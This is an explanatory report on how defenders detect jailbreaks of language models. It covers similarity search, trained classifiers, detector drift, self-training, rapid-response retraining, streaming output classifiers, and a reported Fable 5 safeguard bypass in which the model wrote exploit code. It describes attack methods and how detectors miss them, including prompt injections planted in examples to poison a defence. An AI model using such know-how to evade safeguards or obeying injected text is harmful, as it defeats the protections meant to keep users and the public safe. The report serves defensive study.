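To recognise a reworded jailbreak, a defender can compare meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network computes it, after training that teaches it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of how close two embeddings **a** and **b** are is cosine similarity, which *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) uses to compare new prompts with a database of attacks:

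sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if both lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The values below are invented.

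| Prompt to the publisher's chatbot | Embedding | Similarity to the recorded jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded jailbreak: the retired inspector | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| New variant: the retired judge | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Harmless: a fan wants help writing an inspector's memoirs | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| New family: one of twenty innocent-looking questions | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

Every list in the table has length 5. For the retired judge, the calculation is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags the judge and lets the fan through. To catch the innocent-looking question, the publisher would have to lower the threshold to 0.6, which would also block the fan.

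The same problem appears with real data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024-dimensional embeddings to score prompts by their similarity to the closest entry in a database of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The researchers allowed a false positive rate of about 1%. On a test set made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates, the method caught 91.9% of unsafe prompts in English and between 78.5% and 87.7% after machine translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. An English database can therefore be used to detect familiar attacks in other languages. On the most varied test set, the method caught only 3.3% of the unsafe English prompts. That set includes unsafe prompts without any exploit, so the result is a poor estimate of how many new jailbreaks the method would miss.

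Alanova and colleagues also tested prompts from the dataset that had supplied the recorded attacks. The method caught only 25.6% of those in English, a result that is harder to explain by the choice of test. Some harmless prompts in that dataset were so similar to recorded attacks that the researchers had to set the threshold at about 0.79 to keep false alarms near 1%. For the standard templates, 0.60 was enough, so no single threshold suits a defender who receives both kinds of traffic.

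Adding entries to the database doesn't solve this. A prompt's score is its similarity to the closest entry, so a new entry can raise the score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, an expanded database flags at least as many attacks as before, but also at least as many harmless prompts. Alanova and colleagues tested this with a very low threshold, using first a quarter of the entries and then all of them. The true positive rate for English prompts rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%.

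A database of known jailbreaks is less effective against attacks whose prompts vary more. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each prompt by its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks on record. If the score is low, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. A second check examines the answer. Together these caught every prompt made from two well-known fixed templates. They caught 70% to 77% of prompts from PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, and 78% to 91% from a related method called TAP. PAIR and TAP prompts vary more in meaning, so fewer of them are close to a recorded example.

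Chang and colleagues also replaced words in jailbreaks with synonyms to make them less similar to the recorded ones. More of them got past the similarity search, but the overall detection rate on prompts went up. The researchers suggest that the changes may have made the attacks easier to recognise from the strategy summaries. However, using these summaries is slow. Checking one prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the language model to reply.

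Embeddings also tend to group prompts by subject instead of by exploit. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* tries to avoid this by reducing each prompt to an abstract description of the attack, which it calls the "essence", before computing the embedding. In the publisher's case, the inspector and judge prompts might both be reduced to "adopts a character to obtain a forbidden answer". The method depends on the description capturing the right feature, and a program that has never encountered a particular trick might describe only the harmless story around it.

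### A trained classifier

A defender can also use the record to train a classifier. During training, a program gives the classifier prompts labelled as jailbreaks or harmless and adjusts its internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups. The finished classifier no longer needs the record, but an analyst who wants to know why it flagged a prompt can't look up the matching entry, as they could with a text rule or an embedding.

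Hawkins and colleagues compared several classifiers on data that included 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. To make the data more varied, they translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms. A simple statistical model that used word frequencies caught 84.8% of jailbreaks, and a more flexible one using the same frequencies caught 95.7%. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained further for this task, did best at 98.3%. These are averages over 30 runs, each with a different random division of the data. The researchers don't report a false positive rate for the comparison, so it's unclear how many harmless prompts a defender would have to block to get these results.

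Simple word counts performed well, which suggests that many of the jailbreaks had distinctive vocabulary, such as the mentions of OpenAI and its guidelines described earlier. BERT can also use word order and context, but it will still learn whatever separates the two groups in the training data, whether or not the attack depends on that feature.

A ready-made classifier's average score can hide large gaps in what it catches. When Chang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, it caught every prompt based on the two fixed templates and none of those encoded in Base64. In one comparison, Llama Guard 4, a larger Meta model that also checks answers, caught all the Base64 prompts but only 49% of those based on one template and 65% of those based on the other, although both templates had been public for years.

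### How a fixed detector lost accuracy

To measure drift, Piet and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model on the first month of their data and left it unchanged for the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% by the end.

If a service received 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, a rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% would increase the number missed from 2 a day to 55. Over the whole test, the fixed detector missed 4.2% on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which at the same volume would be about 11,300 missed attempts in 270 days. A steady rise would have averaged only about 2.9%, so much of the increase may have happened well before the end of the test. The timing is uncertain because repeated runs varied by about two percentage points.

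Some missed attempts fail anyway because the model refuses. Among the jailbreaks missed by a retrained version of the detector, 43% drew no harmful response from the test model, Mistral-7B. If the same share applied here, about 31 of the 55 daily misses would produce a harmful answer. A model with stronger safety training would probably refuse more.

Piet and colleagues think the drift occurs because developers train new models to resist popular jailbreaks, and users then switch to exploits that still work. Smaller detectors performed worse as the jailbreaks changed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the three-billion-parameter detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining, while one about a third of that size caught 93.5%.

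The exact figure of 5.5% depends heavily on how the researchers built the dataset. Most of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from a few dozen exploits, so one popular exploit can have a large effect. If it accounted for one draw in twenty and the detector never recognised it, the miss rate would rise by five percentage points. A few unfamiliar exploits could therefore have caused the decline, while the detector still recognised nearly everything else.

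The drift was also fairly slow, but it may be faster outside this dataset, which contains single-message universal jailbreaks written by people, mostly from one website. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations did not become steadily more complex over time, which is consistent with people reusing and modifying familiar methods. But a new jailbreak can be simple, so stable complexity does not rule out new families.

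Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. Attackers who adapt to a published defence usually beat it.

### Two tests of novelty

The drift experiment used newer jailbreaks of a broadly familiar kind. Two other experiments tested detectors on methods deliberately excluded from the training data, with almost opposite results.

| | Hawkins and colleagues | Piet and colleagues |
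|---|---|---|
| Detector | BERT, 110 million parameters | Language model with 3 billion parameters, retrained weekly |
| Jailbreaks used for training | Prompts from public collections, minus one type | Universal jailbreaks from 2023, nearly all written by people |
| Method kept out of training | One of five types, such as role play | Text from two automated search methods |
| Familiar jailbreaks caught | 98.3% | 99.7% at a 0.1% false positive rate |
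| Unfamiliar jailbreaks caught | 92% to 100%, depending on the type | 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts |

Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only some of their jailbreaks by type, so they trained a classifier to label the rest. For each of five types, they then trained a detector on the prompts without that label and tested it on the prompts with it. The detectors caught all the prompts that told the model to act as a superior AI and all those that claimed administrator mode. They caught 96% of character role play, 96% of prompts that asked the model to simulate a jailbroken AI, and 92% of ethical appeals.

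The removed types were similar to others that stayed in the training data. Three of the five belonged to a broader group of prompts that claim special privileges for the user or the model. When the researchers removed administrator mode, for example, the detector could still learn from the superior AI prompts. Ethical appeals were the least like the others and had the lowest detection rate, and Hawkins and colleagues concluded that a more distinct strategy is harder to detect. Labelling errors may also have helped the detector. The type classifier was over 80% accurate for each label, but its errors could have left some prompts of the removed type in the training data under another label.

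Piet and colleagues combined each of 24 GCG texts and 32 AutoDAN texts with 50 harmful requests, making 1,200 GCG prompts and 1,600 AutoDAN prompts. About three-quarters of the prompts drew a harmful response. The detection rates in the table count all the prompts, not just the successful ones. A method that examined the model's outputs flagged more than four times as many prompts.

Both results can be correct because the two experiments removed different amounts of the features a detector can recognise. Ethical appeals and role plays are different strategies, but both may mention the model's rules, its maker and what it is normally forbidden to do, so removing one type from training still leaves plenty of examples of this vocabulary. A typical GCG prompt contains a plain harmful request and a string of odd text, with no role play or arguments about policy. A detector trained on handwritten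 jailbreaks is unlikely to have learned to treat such a string as a sign of an attack. Weekly retraining did not change this because the new data contained more handwritten jailbreaks and no GCG prompts.

The AutoDAN results show how much detection depends on what the database contains. Chang and colleagues caught 100% of their AutoDAN prompts, compared with 9% for Piet and colleagues. Chang and colleagues observed that their prompts looked different from each other but repeatedly used the idea of having the model play a version of itself in developer mode. Their database already contained many jailbreaks with this idea, which shows that a prompt from a new program can closely resemble an old handwritten jailbreak. The two experiments may have used different kinds of text, though, because researchers have published two different search methods under the name AutoDAN.

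Other tests found large gaps between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the detector Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts may have been in its training data, in which case the higher figure partly reflects memory. They were also more openly harmful than the new ones, which hid their purpose in a plausible context. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) kept the subject matter constant by using the same 100 unsafe requests throughout. Another detector, LlamaGuard-8B, blocked 72% of the plain requests and did substantially worse when three jailbreak methods were applied to them.

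A detector's ranking against other defences can change with the attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports two automated attacks on a set of defences. A genetic search, which repeatedly alters and combines prompts, beat a guard model in 3% of attempts. A search directed by a language model beat it in about 19%, although it typically tried only 24 candidates for each harmful behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search. A prompt that reminded the model to refuse showed the opposite pattern, failing against 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of those directed by a language model. Testing only the genetic search would therefore greatly overestimate the guard model's advantage.

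### Where the delay comes from

A new family of jailbreaks can cause harm from its first successful use, but several things have to happen before a database can recognise it, starting with someone discovering it. A successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation in the provider's logs, and the detector that missed it won't flag it.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this step in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. Their program tests whether any source on record, meaning an attack method used on a particular model, could have produced a series of attack prompts. For each known source, the program uses the target model's internal activity to measure how far a new prompt is from that source's typical prompts. It then calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of the source's recorded prompts that are at least as far from the typical ones as the new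 prompt is. If a source has 99 recorded prompts and 4 of them are at least that far away, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

A low p-value for one source proves little, because the prompt may come from another source on record. The program therefore converts the p-values into scores that rise as the fit gets worse, then averages the last ten scores for each source. It keeps only the average for the source that fits best. If that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the program raises an alarm.

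This version detected about 46% of unseen sources. Another version, which accumulated evidence over the whole series, detected about 65%, but prompts from before the attacker switched methods could influence it for longer. Both assume a series of attack prompts in which the source changes only occasionally. A provider would first have to separate such a series from its ordinary traffic, which is difficult if the attacks are new and its detector misses them.

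Jailbreaks used privately can take much longer to discover. People who rely on a jailbreak have a reason not to publish it, because the developer may then block it. Piet and colleagues could collect only what people had posted or sent through a public research service, so their dataset can't show how long jailbreaks circulate privately. It also leaves out some public use, because the researchers treated each JailbreakChat exploit as widely known from the day its net votes peaked and ignored everything before that. A deployed detector would have had to deal with the exploit during that earlier period too.

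After someone outside the company finds a jailbreak, the company still has to hear about it. The finder might report it directly, but might also post it on a forum or spend months writing a paper. Chang and colleagues' system searches for new datasets and papers at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly. It selects datasets partly by popularity, so a jailbreak may have to appear in a widely used collection before the system can collect the exact prompt. The system can add a summary of an attack strategy only after a paper describing it is published.

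Labelling takes time because a reported prompt may be a failed attempt, an ordinary harmful request or a story that works only once. Someone also has to decide which part of the prompt is the exploit. Piet and colleagues consider it too expensive to have people label every incoming prompt. Chang and colleagues avoid manual work by extracting prompts from popular datasets automatically, but even a widely used dataset can have poor labels, as the problems with JailbreakHub show. A labelling error can then make the detector flag harmless prompts that resemble the mislabelled one.

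A defender can add a text rule or an embedding without training anything, an advantage that *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also notes, but a classifier must be retrained. With weekly retraining, a newly labelled jailbreak waits an average of three and a half days for the next round to start, and with monthly retraining, about 15 days. Training on the detector's own labels or on a few examples of the new attack can reduce the delay, but a person or system still has to recognise the first examples.

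Finally, the defender has to test and release the update. Even a single new embedding can cause false alarms, and a retrained classifier may change its decisions about prompts unrelated to the new jailbreak. In the Fable 5 dispute, 18 days passed between the export controls and Anthropic's announcement of a new classifier, even though the company already knew which technique it had to block.

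## How quickly a defence can learn a new jailbreak

A defender with good examples of a new jailbreak can retrain a small detector within a day. Getting the examples often takes longer, because someone has to notice the attack and label it. Researchers have tried to shorten the process by letting detectors label their own training data and by having language models write extra examples of each new attack.

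### Training a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues found that their detector needed human labels only for its first month. After that, they used self-training, in which the current detector labelled all the new prompts each week. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added the prompts to the training data and trained a new detector on everything collected so far.

Self-training produced the rise in detection from 95.8% to 99.7% mentioned earlier, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector retrained weekly with correct labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%, so human labelling would not have measurably improved detection.

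A detector can learn from its own answers if new jailbreaks differ only a little from old ones. Suppose the publisher's detector was trained on the retired inspector jailbreak, and a reader tries a similar one with a retired judge. The detector flags the new prompt, which then becomes a training example. If someone sends a judge's courtroom transcript a week later, the retrained detector catches it, where the original might have missed it.

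If a jailbreak is too different from earlier ones, the same process makes the detector worse. The detector labels the first of the twenty innocent-looking questions as harmless, and its replacement learns that wrong label. The method therefore depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, and Piet and colleagues say it would perform poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared. The many repeated exploits in their dataset may have made the task easier than it would be in practice.

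The first detector also has to be good enough to label the second week's prompts correctly. Piet and colleagues tested this by starting with only one week of human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Detector | One month of starting labels | One week of starting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
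| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With one week of starting labels, self-training recovered less than half of the possible improvement, and the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining less often removed even this benefit. The detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. But with a month of starting labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining in the last month of data. Having more labels at the start seems to matter more than retraining often, at least when jailbreaks change this slowly.

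Attempts to save computing power also reduced accuracy. Piet and colleagues tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, which should contain most of the unfamiliar prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% achieved without retraining. The detector probably also mislabels these uncertain prompts most often. Retraining a model about a third of the size on its own labels raised its detection rate only from 93.5% to 94.6%, while correct labels raised it to 99.7%. The researchers ran these tests only once, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

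### Learning from a single example

Unlike self-training, which adapts to gradual change without anyone pointing out a new attack, rapid response starts when someone has found one. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed it in *Rapid Response* (2024) as an alternative to building a defence that resists every possible jailbreak. They noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. With rapid response, a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples, block the whole class of attacks they belong to.

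One example is not enough to train a classifier, so the researchers used a technique they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied it to the different request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts per strategy, across many harmful requests.

They tested five ways of using the examples:

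- A language model writes text rules that match the attacks.
- Further training teaches an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2, to recognise them.
- A simple statistical classifier learns from their embeddings.
- Llama Guard 2 receives the five most similar examples each time it checks a prompt.
- A language model writes a reminder about safety, which the system adds to the user's prompt.

The researchers tested defences against six attack strategies. For each, they measured the attack success rate on new prompts of the kind already shown to the defences and on an altered version that the defences had not been shown.

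| Strategy | Observed version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps revising the request | The same, with translated or misspelt words and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The user also dictates a cooperative opening |
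| Many-shot | Examples of compliance fill the prompt | More examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards the request | The same, with encoded messages |
| Cipher | A letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes | Morse code |

Further training of Llama Guard 2 worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the observed versions and more than 15-fold on the altered ones, averaged over three target models. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that had succeeded before, about 4 observed and 64 altered ones would still succeed. Text rules also cut the success rate of the observed versions more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed.

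Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both versions. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did.

All the altered attacks are new variants in this report's sense, because the researchers had already given the defences an example of the same strategy. An attack in Morse code, for instance, still uses a cipher. The researchers never withheld a whole strategy, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't show how well the classifier would block attacks from a new family before anyone had found an example.

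Some of the generated examples were also faulty. One decoded to a garbled version of the intended request about breaking into a network. Such examples could still teach a classifier to flag anything written in that code, including harmless messages. Peng and colleagues adjusted the trained classifier to keep the refusal rate for ordinary chatbot prompts about the same, but those prompts probably include few harmless messages in code, so the refusal rate might not reveal this problem.

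The study assumes that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks by analysing the answers afterwards, even if this is too slow to stop them at the time. Peng and colleagues write that, in practice, developers would need to find jailbreaks before malicious users have done much damage, which is easier if most of the people who discover them are well-meaning and use similar methods. Developers would also need procedures for testing and releasing updates quickly. Even then, rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. It suits misuse that requires a long series of answers, because the developer has time to intervene.

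### Finding the first examples automatically

Later systems try to automate the discovery that Peng and colleagues took for granted. *AdaptiveGuard* looks for prompts that are unlike its training data. Its detector is a small language model that represents each prompt *x* as a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance between this list and the average list, μ, for a group of training prompts:

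*d*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)]

Here Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. For a single number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a prompt that scores 16 has a distance of 3. The detector calculates one distance to the safe training prompts and another to the unsafe ones. If both distances exceed a threshold, it treats the prompt as new and updates a small part of itself.

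This detector recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in the researchers' test. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, although some attacks took as many as 38. Training it on jailbreaks as examples of unusual input probably helped.

However, a harmful prompt does not have to look unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested *AdaptiveGuard* on six new threats that had passed a commercial detector. Three were jailbreak techniques, and three were harmful subjects that the detector had never learned about, such as misinformation about physical safety. *AdaptiveGuard* did not react to two of the harmful subjects. For the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts as unusual.

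Chang and colleagues use the output check to find new examples for the prompt check. When a jailbreak gets past the prompt check but the output check catches the answer, the system saves the prompt in its database. With an initially empty database, the system's detection performance rose from 0.033 to 0.800, on a scale from 0 to 1, after an average of about 90 attack prompts. The system can learn an unfamiliar exploit this way only if the output check catches the resulting answer.

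### A detector that a company updates within a day

Ming and colleagues describe a system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update its 1.7-billion-parameter detector. Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. The researchers consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so much. For each new threat, the team confirms the problem and supplies a description and at least 30 examples.

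Language models then write about 4,000 training examples. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out how it changes a request and apply the same changes to harmful and harmless requests. For example, one technique rewrites requests in classical Chinese, so the training data includes harmless questions in classical Chinese. This teaches the detector not to treat the style as a sign of harm. The examples in Peng and colleagues' study did not include such pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

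The system next checks the examples and tests the current detector on them. It keeps every example that the detector gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This selection matters because a detector can be too lenient on some prompts and too strict on others. Before the updates, Sangfor's detector missed more than half of the harmful requests about gambling but flagged about 67% of harmless role-play prompts. After training on the selected examples, it caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling requests and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless role-play prompts.

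Updating the detector took 16 hours, or 24 if it needed a second stage of training. People worked for about two of those hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. From April to June, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a rare language, in which the models that generate the training examples were not proficient enough.

These times are counted from when the team begins confirming a threat, so they exclude any time the attack went unnoticed. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't learn attacks that build up gradually over a conversation.

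The results also show that an update for one threat can do little to help with the next. Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls when a detector misses attacks or flags harmless prompts. The original detector scored 58.0 on a jailbreak that hides requests in mathematical symbols, and 68.7 after five updates for other threats. The sixth update, which trained it on this technique, raised the score to 97.0. The final score was 92.4 on a separate set of prompts made with a published attack of the same kind, so the detector had learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's own examples.

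### Poisoning the examples

Attackers can influence a defence that learns from their attacks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates this against the rapid response method. The attacker puts a prompt injection inside a jailbreak that the defender will use as an example. The language model that writes variants of that example follows the hidden instructions, and the classifier learns from the corrupted variants.

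In one test, an attack designed to make the classifier block harmless questions about professional law caused it to flag 98% of them. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers used a model trained to resist prompt injection to write the variants. They expect automated searches could find injections that work on such models too.

An attack like this can succeed without helping anyone obtain a harmful answer. If a detector blocks nearly every question about law, lawyers will stop using the service or the company will have to switch the detector off. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation at the start of each update to make their system harder to poison. The two hours of human work therefore provide some protection, and removing them would save little time.

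### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, three days after its release on June 9. Anthropic had released it together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

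Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on June 11, according to Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). One of the report's sources said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. A Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) said Jassy was not the only technology executive to express concern that week.

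Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false alarms. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

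The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about variants. The 18-day gap between the controls and their removal does not show how long it takes to train a classifier, because the company also had to examine the evidence and satisfy the government. Sangfor's updates took less than a day, but Sangfor did not need a government's permission to restore its product.

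### Two accounts of how serious the bypass was

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. They told Cai and Haslett that the model posed security risks and that they had come to doubt its safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

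Anthropic gave its first account on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

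The company also said its staff, the US and UK governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that no leading developer could meet. Anthropic expected people to eventually find universal jailbreaks too, and said it aimed to ensure that developing them would require substantial resources and to stop them quickly.

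On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The company had tested eight other models on the same task, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

The exploit code makes this conclusion less clear. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list includes exploit development, which the company considers high-risk even though security professionals do it legitimately. Fable 5 may therefore have produced something its safeguards were supposed to stop, even if an attacker could have got it elsewhere. The officials' doubts about the safeguards and Anthropic's claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new could both be justified.

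The evidence that the other models could do the same work comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether temporary withdrawal was a reasonable precaution while the government investigated.

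### A proposed severity scale

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

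An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds the results to find its level.

| Measure | What raises the score | What gives a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill | *No example given* |
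| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

A jailbreak with no capability gain always gets the lowest rating. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

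Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of cyberattack is rated CJS-4, while one that produces a standard database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The same jailbreak can receive different ratings at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. Today, every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be rated CJS-0. A rating can also rise if someone publishes a previously secret technique.

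If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the Fable 5 bypass would presumably also be rated CJS-0. The rating depends almost entirely on that comparison with weaker models. With the scale, both sides have a clearer question to argue about, but a government is unlikely to accept the answer if only the developer has done the testing. Outside researchers could repeat much of the comparison, since several of the models are publicly available.

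### Paying and asking for reports

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Peng and colleagues recommend bounties for jailbreaks because they can help developers learn about an attack before malicious users exploit it. They cite a programme that Anthropic expanded in 2024.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, the company promised to start introducing temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards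 for independent testing.

A report can give the defender a working example and an explanation of the method, which would otherwise take time to extract from the logs. The defender still has to check it, because someone could submit a poisoned example of the kind used in *Rapid Poison*. A reporting programme also only reaches people who are willing to disclose what they have found, so the developer would have to discover other jailbreaks from the model's answers or from users' activity.

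## Judging the model's outputs to catch unknown jailbreaks

A developer can look for unreported jailbreaks by examining what the model writes, because a jailbreak, whatever its method, succeeds only if the model produces something that its safeguards should have stopped. For example, a reader might try to make a publisher's chatbot reveal the murderer in a novel by posing as a judge, writing in cipher or using a trick that nobody has recorded. If the attack works, a detector that recognises the murderer's name in the answer can catch it without recognising the trick.

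Judging outputs works only if the forbidden material appears in the answer in readable form and the detector can recognise it as forbidden. The second requirement is easier to meet in an experiment than on a public service. Wang and colleagues write the test for a successful attack as JUDGE(*R*, *G*), which is true if the response *R* achieves the harmful goal *G*. Researchers who launch an attack know *G* because they chose it, but a deployed detector has only the response, and perhaps the prompt, and must work out whether there was a harmful goal at all.

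### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check on the finished text would come after the user had read it. The output classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* instead uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It updates this estimate after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A separate input classifier checks the prompt first.

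Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. A constitution about chemical weapons might allow school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests writes example requests and answers for each item on the list. These examples are also translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreak methods. To block a new subject, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

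A single high score is enough to end an answer, even if later words would have brought the score down again. Anthropic therefore trains the output classifier on a mixture of its current score, *s*ₜ, and its highest score so far:

*p* = (1 − *ω*) × *s*ₜ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Suppose the scores for four successive words are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. At the fourth word, *p* is 0.2 if *ω* is 0 and 0.8 if *ω* is 1. Training starts with *ω* at 0, because every word then provides a correction and learning is stable. The value rises to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete, so that the classifier learns to avoid isolated high scores in harmless answers.

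The system may still stop an answer only after the user has seen harmful text. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7%. Anthropic then examined the answers that only the output classifier had caught, cutting each one off where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the visible part was already harmful. If these count as failures, the share blocked falls to about 95.5%. Software errors can also delay the stop. During one public test, a mistake in the surrounding code let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant briefly appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

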